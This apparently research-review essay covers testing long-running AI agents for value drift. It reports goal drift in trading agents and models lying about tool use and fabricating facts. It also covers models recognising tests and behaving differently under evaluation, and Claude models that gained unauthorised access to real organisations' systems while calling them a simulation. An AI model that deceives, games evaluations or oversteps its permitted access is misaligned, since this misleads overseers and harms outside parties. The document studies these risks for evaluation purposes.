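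If they are right, days and tokens are poor measures of exposure for an agent. A hundred honest negotiations might make the timber agent more reliably honest, while ten evasive ones might make it less so. The hazard would then fall for some copies and rise for others, depending on how their first weeks went.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was artificial. Real agents rarely have two goals so neatly opposed, and the test was too easy for the best model, so they advised against using it to compare future models. The agents also kept everything in one long text instead of writing notes and retrieving them months later.

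*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment on newer models with ten seeds. Emails and news articles urged the agents to abandon profit for lower emissions, but apart from minor fluctuations every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 quarters. However, several of the newer models continued to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini and inherited a history of drifting. In the version with a temporary goal, two models consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters after inheriting a 16-quarter temporary phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-quarter one. Most of the others identified the right goal and bought the right shares, but didn't sell the wrong ones.

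Newer models resisted pressure much better, but a longer bad history was still harder to escape than a shorter one. The effect also depended heavily on the setting, and differed when the agents ranked emergency room patients. All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how the risk varies than of how large it is in current agents.

Results from real work differ. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long coding sessions from 29 donors. The longest session they studied in detail ran to 9,643 agent steps. At various points they copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the original. They compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of the same length,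 scoring from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the model's usual cautious manner. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after real work than after filler.

The shift had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the session, and shrank slightly afterwards. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Transcripts of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real working material in general rather than anything that built up in a particular session. A 30-day trial would detect such a change on the first day.

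But stating a favourite programming language is a change in manner rather than values, and the measurement was unreliable. Across the full set of sessions, five AI judges disagreed about whether the average shift was positive or negative. Models also differed widely, with Opus 5 shifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifting in tests added in September 2026. The method of questioning a throwaway copy is probably more useful here than the result, because testers could use it to check an agent throughout a full-length run without disturbing it.

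*Agent Drift* (2026) reports drift that speeds up with time. It puts the median onset of detectable drift at 73 interactions, and its stability score falls more than twice as fast between interactions 300 and 400 as in the first 100. These figures come from a simulation model, not measurements of real agents, so they illustrate what a rising hazard would look like but are not evidence that one exists.

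These results would not justify a φ of 0.99 for the timber agent. The trading experiments suggest that risk can rise as a run gets longer if the agent's history contains behaviour that conflicts with its goal, as dozens of notes about leaving out awkward facts would. The coding sessions suggest that some changes happen early and then level off. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of its own notes.

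### Forecasting from many separate conversations

Developers have a promising way to predict some rare behaviour from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that behaves well on 1,000 test queries will do something harmful on 100,000. They estimated how likely each query was to produce bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that never produces a harmful answer in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one.

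They then looked at how the worst queries get worse as the sample grows. If p is the highest probability to expect among n queries, their method assumes that, for large n,

−log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n.

The exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵, the exponent has shrunk by a sixth. It should shrink by a sixth of its remaining size at 10,000 queries, giving a probability of about one in 15,000, and again at 100,000, giving about one in 3,000. The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in each test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

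Jones and colleagues used small sets of queries to forecast a model's worst responses across up to 1,000 times as many queries, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual worst result among 90,000. They also gave a model instructions for many different jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. They point out that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

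Like the mileage formulas, this method extrapolates from a small number of separate trials to a large number of the same kind. Unlike the rule of three, it can predict failures that the test never produced. But every query starts with a fresh model, and the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Agents on their 150th day come from a different distribution than agents on their first. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the distribution, and they note that even data from a trial release doesn't account for changes over time.

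Measuring probabilities could still help with drift. A tester could copy the timber agent on day 1, day 10, day 20 and day 30, put each copy through the same tempting negotiation thousands of times, and measure how often it deceives the supplier. If the rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the developer would have a reason to lower φ that simply counting drifted agents would not reveal. A flat rate would be some reason to raise φ, though it wouldn't rule out a change that begins on day 60.

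## Whether a simulated deployment predicts an agent's real conduct

In one respect, an agent's world is easier to simulate than a street. A driving simulator has to approximate how light falls on wet asphalt and how tyres grip it, whereas a laboratory can exactly copy the e-mails and price lists that the timber agent reads. It can also copy the software the agent uses, with every file as it stood on a given day. The suppliers who write the e-mails are much harder to simulate, but developers have enormous logs of what real people wrote to earlier models and can replay them.

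### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took logged conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

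The driving record lacks this check. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed those forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They improved the simulation after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The table gives rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
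|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search.

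Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They were better than OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the older tests.

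On average, the simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave no better than simply assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which categories will have them.

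To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran a test similar to Waabi's paired drives. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations and compared the results with its real record. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this test, so they came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the version in the product. They have since fixed it. OpenAI's first simulation of its own product was not an exact copy, though an exact copy of a text environment may be possible.

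Rare failures are as much of a problem here as on the road. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, but add that it wouldn't reveal a failure caused by a new ability that the old conversations never required. Simulated deployment can catch some new kinds of misbehaviour, since an audit of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is only one example, and the misbehaviour was fairly common.

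Agents' work is harder to replay than conversation because agents edit files and send messages, which a tester can't let an unreleased model do on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated continuations side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

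This is good support for the favourable case, at least for code. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones. The evidence may not extend to work that involves outside parties such as timber suppliers, because a developer can retrieve last March's code from an archive but can't restore the suppliers as they were then.

These forecasts all concern a model's next action. In driving terms, the method is open-loop replay that stops after one move. If a developer replays the fifth month of the timber agent's work with a new model, the memory still contains the old agent's notes. The replay shows how the new model treats a supplier given those notes, but not what notes the new model would have written itself. Old conversations may have been a good enough starting point for new models because the user supplies much of the history in a chat, whereas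 an agent that works alone for months writes most of its own.

Forecast errors that are tolerable for a single reply also matter more over a long run. If the timber agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting change at each negotiation, about 9.5% of agents will have changed after 100 negotiations. A forecast that underestimated the chance per negotiation by a factor of five would give about 2%.

Even without memory, misbehaviour rates in many categories varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions in that period.

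### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike driving software, a language model sometimes reasons about whether its situation is real, and it may then behave the way it infers the testers want. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how reliably it rated a test as more test-like than a real record, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

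The models often have obvious clues to go on. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways. They asked it directly whether a record came from a test, and they searched its written reasoning both for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how the overseers would judge it. (Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its developers, and tests for reward hacking check whether it cheats to get a good score.)

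| Material | Called a test when asked | Said so in its reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognizable as tests. Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real ones, which is the strongest argument for building tests from logs. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a developer has to start from an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that such conversations carry traces of the model that wrote them. Every model they tested rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than the other records. The differences between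 model families remained even after a different model rewrote the last nine messages.

Models also seem to be mentioning tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the share of cases in which they did so rose from 1–2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% with an experimental model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

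However, how often models mention a test depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned one less than 5% of the time in every condition. Readings from inside the models may also be misleading. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that the usual readings respond mainly to the layout of a benchmark question.

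Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Hobbhahn recounts that when Anthropic weakened the internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how readily they complied with requests in different contexts.

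*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that the effect can also go the other way, because a model may agree to harmful requests more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that one open model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request for a test of its abilities than when it took it for a test of its safety.

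A tester can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its behavior in tests and in real use still differed by 7 percentage points. In a second, smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent recognition is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

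Long runs provide less evidence about drift if agents recognise that they are in a laboratory. Suppose 299 full-length runs finish without drift, which would normally limit the six-month risk to 1%. If the agents recognised the laboratory in nine runs out of ten, and would have behaved well in those runs whatever their values, only about 30 runs count as evidence, and these limit the risk to 9.5%. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to notice the simulation. If each simulated negotiation has a 2% chance of revealing it, 87% of agents will have noticed by the hundredth negotiation.

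Making the simulator harsher than the road can work for cars, but this remedy is less effective for an agent that can recognize a simulation. If a laboratory offers the timber agent a bribe every morning to make the test harsher than real life, the agent may well conclude from the bribes that it is in a laboratory.

Comparing an agent with its earlier self avoids part of the problem. If the agent behaves 5 points better in tests than in deployment on both day 1 and day 30, the 5 points cancel out in the comparison. This fails if the agent gets better at spotting tests in the meantime. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked for this distortion in two small models after deliberately changing them by further training. The models' answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed no less than their answers to the others.

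Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change if the model reasons step by step before it answers. The further training used medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, one model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful, but with reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Customers often turn reasoning down to save money, so a laboratory that tests the timber agent only with full reasoning could miss a change that its customers would see. The operational profile should therefore include settings like this.

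### Agents that mistake the real world for a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the opposite error. Four of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. This happened in seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work.

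In July the company had attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. It later decided it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away signs that its surroundings were real. Investigators afterwards showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded this after only about 1% of its actions.

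The model's answers also changed as the run went on. The investigators returned to many points in the record and asked it whether its actions might affect anyone real. The share of answers acknowledging that possibility was as high as 88% soon after the model had settled on its plan. It fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred actions, and later almost to zero, before rising to around 30% near the end. Reminders to stay within the exercise also became less effective after a few turns. A reminder stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

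This change shows that an agent's recent actions can alter how it interprets its situation within hours, even when the model stays the same. A test that lasted a few turns would have recorded only the early, more cautious answers. The change isn't value drift, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond their assigned task, and nothing suggests that it outlasted the run.

Anthropic had found no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no legitimate solution. It has since built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake, this time correctly, so the recreation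 can't show whether the newer models would hold back if the systems were real. The rates are probably also too high, because the testing program actively tries to provoke bad behaviour.

In one of the incidents, a model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The investigators replayed the run many times from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The replays were a better guide here than the real event, because the event happened only once and its record alone might have suggested that the model stops when it meets a real victim.

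The incidents and the evidence on test recognition together mean that a laboratory may not know whether its results are too favourable or too harsh, because an agent that suspects a test may behave either better or worse. More realistic tests help with agents that would behave better, but not necessarily with the others. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If an agent has learned that rules matter less in a simulation and can no longer tell simulation from deployment, it may also take rules less seriously in deployment.

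### What a scenario library for drift would contain

Developers of self-driving cars build their libraries of test scenarios partly from problems that occur on the road. Anthropic did much the same when it made the incidents a standard part of its testing before each release. Other records of agents' misconduct are public. Li and colleagues used one such record, a collection of real coding sessions in which agents acted without permission, went beyond their task or deleted data.

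A record of misconduct doesn't show drift, because it doesn't show that the same agent would have behaved better earlier. The studies of deployed systems that Kaplan reviews measure change over time by comparing different versions of a model, or tests of a model on different dates. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI may have updated the model between the tests, since it can do so without changing the name. None of these studies follows an agent as its memory fills up, and it is unclear whether any developer keeps such records of agents at work.

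A useful entry would need dated copies of the agent's memory, its instructions and settings, and the messages it received. For the timber agent, these records would include six months of a company's confidential negotiations. Near misses would also be worth recording, such as a week when the agent left out awkward facts until the purchasing manager permanently corrected the behavior. So would the histories of agents that never drifted, because without them nobody could work out how often drift happens.

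The larger difficulty is length. A driving scenario can last a few seconds because a car, unlike an agent with a memory, starts each one unchanged. Let m be the contents of the memory, x the situation, and f(m, x) the chance that the agent deceives a supplier. If Pₜ(m, x) is how often that combination occurs on day t, the rate of deception on that day is

rₜ = Σ Pₜ(m, x) f(m, x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of memory and situation. A library of short episodes, run on new agents, measures f only for an empty memory. It tests the values the agent has now and leaves open how they will change.

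Running the same episodes on saved copies of older agents would give estimates of f for longer memories. But it wouldn't show how often agents develop such memories, which is Pₜ. Only full-length runs or agents already deployed can supply that. If the memories came from an older model's agents, the new model might also have developed different ones.

The library would also need whole histories, because the order of events may matter. A temptation in the first week, before the agent has any honest habits to copy, could affect it differently from the same temptation in the twentieth. There are about 75 million ways to place five temptations among 100 negotiations, and 7.5 trillion if each can be one of ten kinds. A developer that can draw histories at random from real work doesn't have to run them all, but a hand-written library would cover almost none of them. The simulated suppliers would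 also have to adapt, since a real supplier who catches the agent in a half-truth will deal with it differently next time. Some pressures, such as year-end targets, follow the calendar, and a laboratory that compresses six months into three days would have to script them.

Each value would need its own score. When Kaplan tried questions on seven aspects of a model's conduct, the overall score didn't change, although two aspects had clearly shifted. Kaplan also compared each model with itself to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Without this kind of check, a tester who sees the timber agent deceive suppliers in 0.4% of episodes in January and 0.9% in June can't tell whether the agent has changed.
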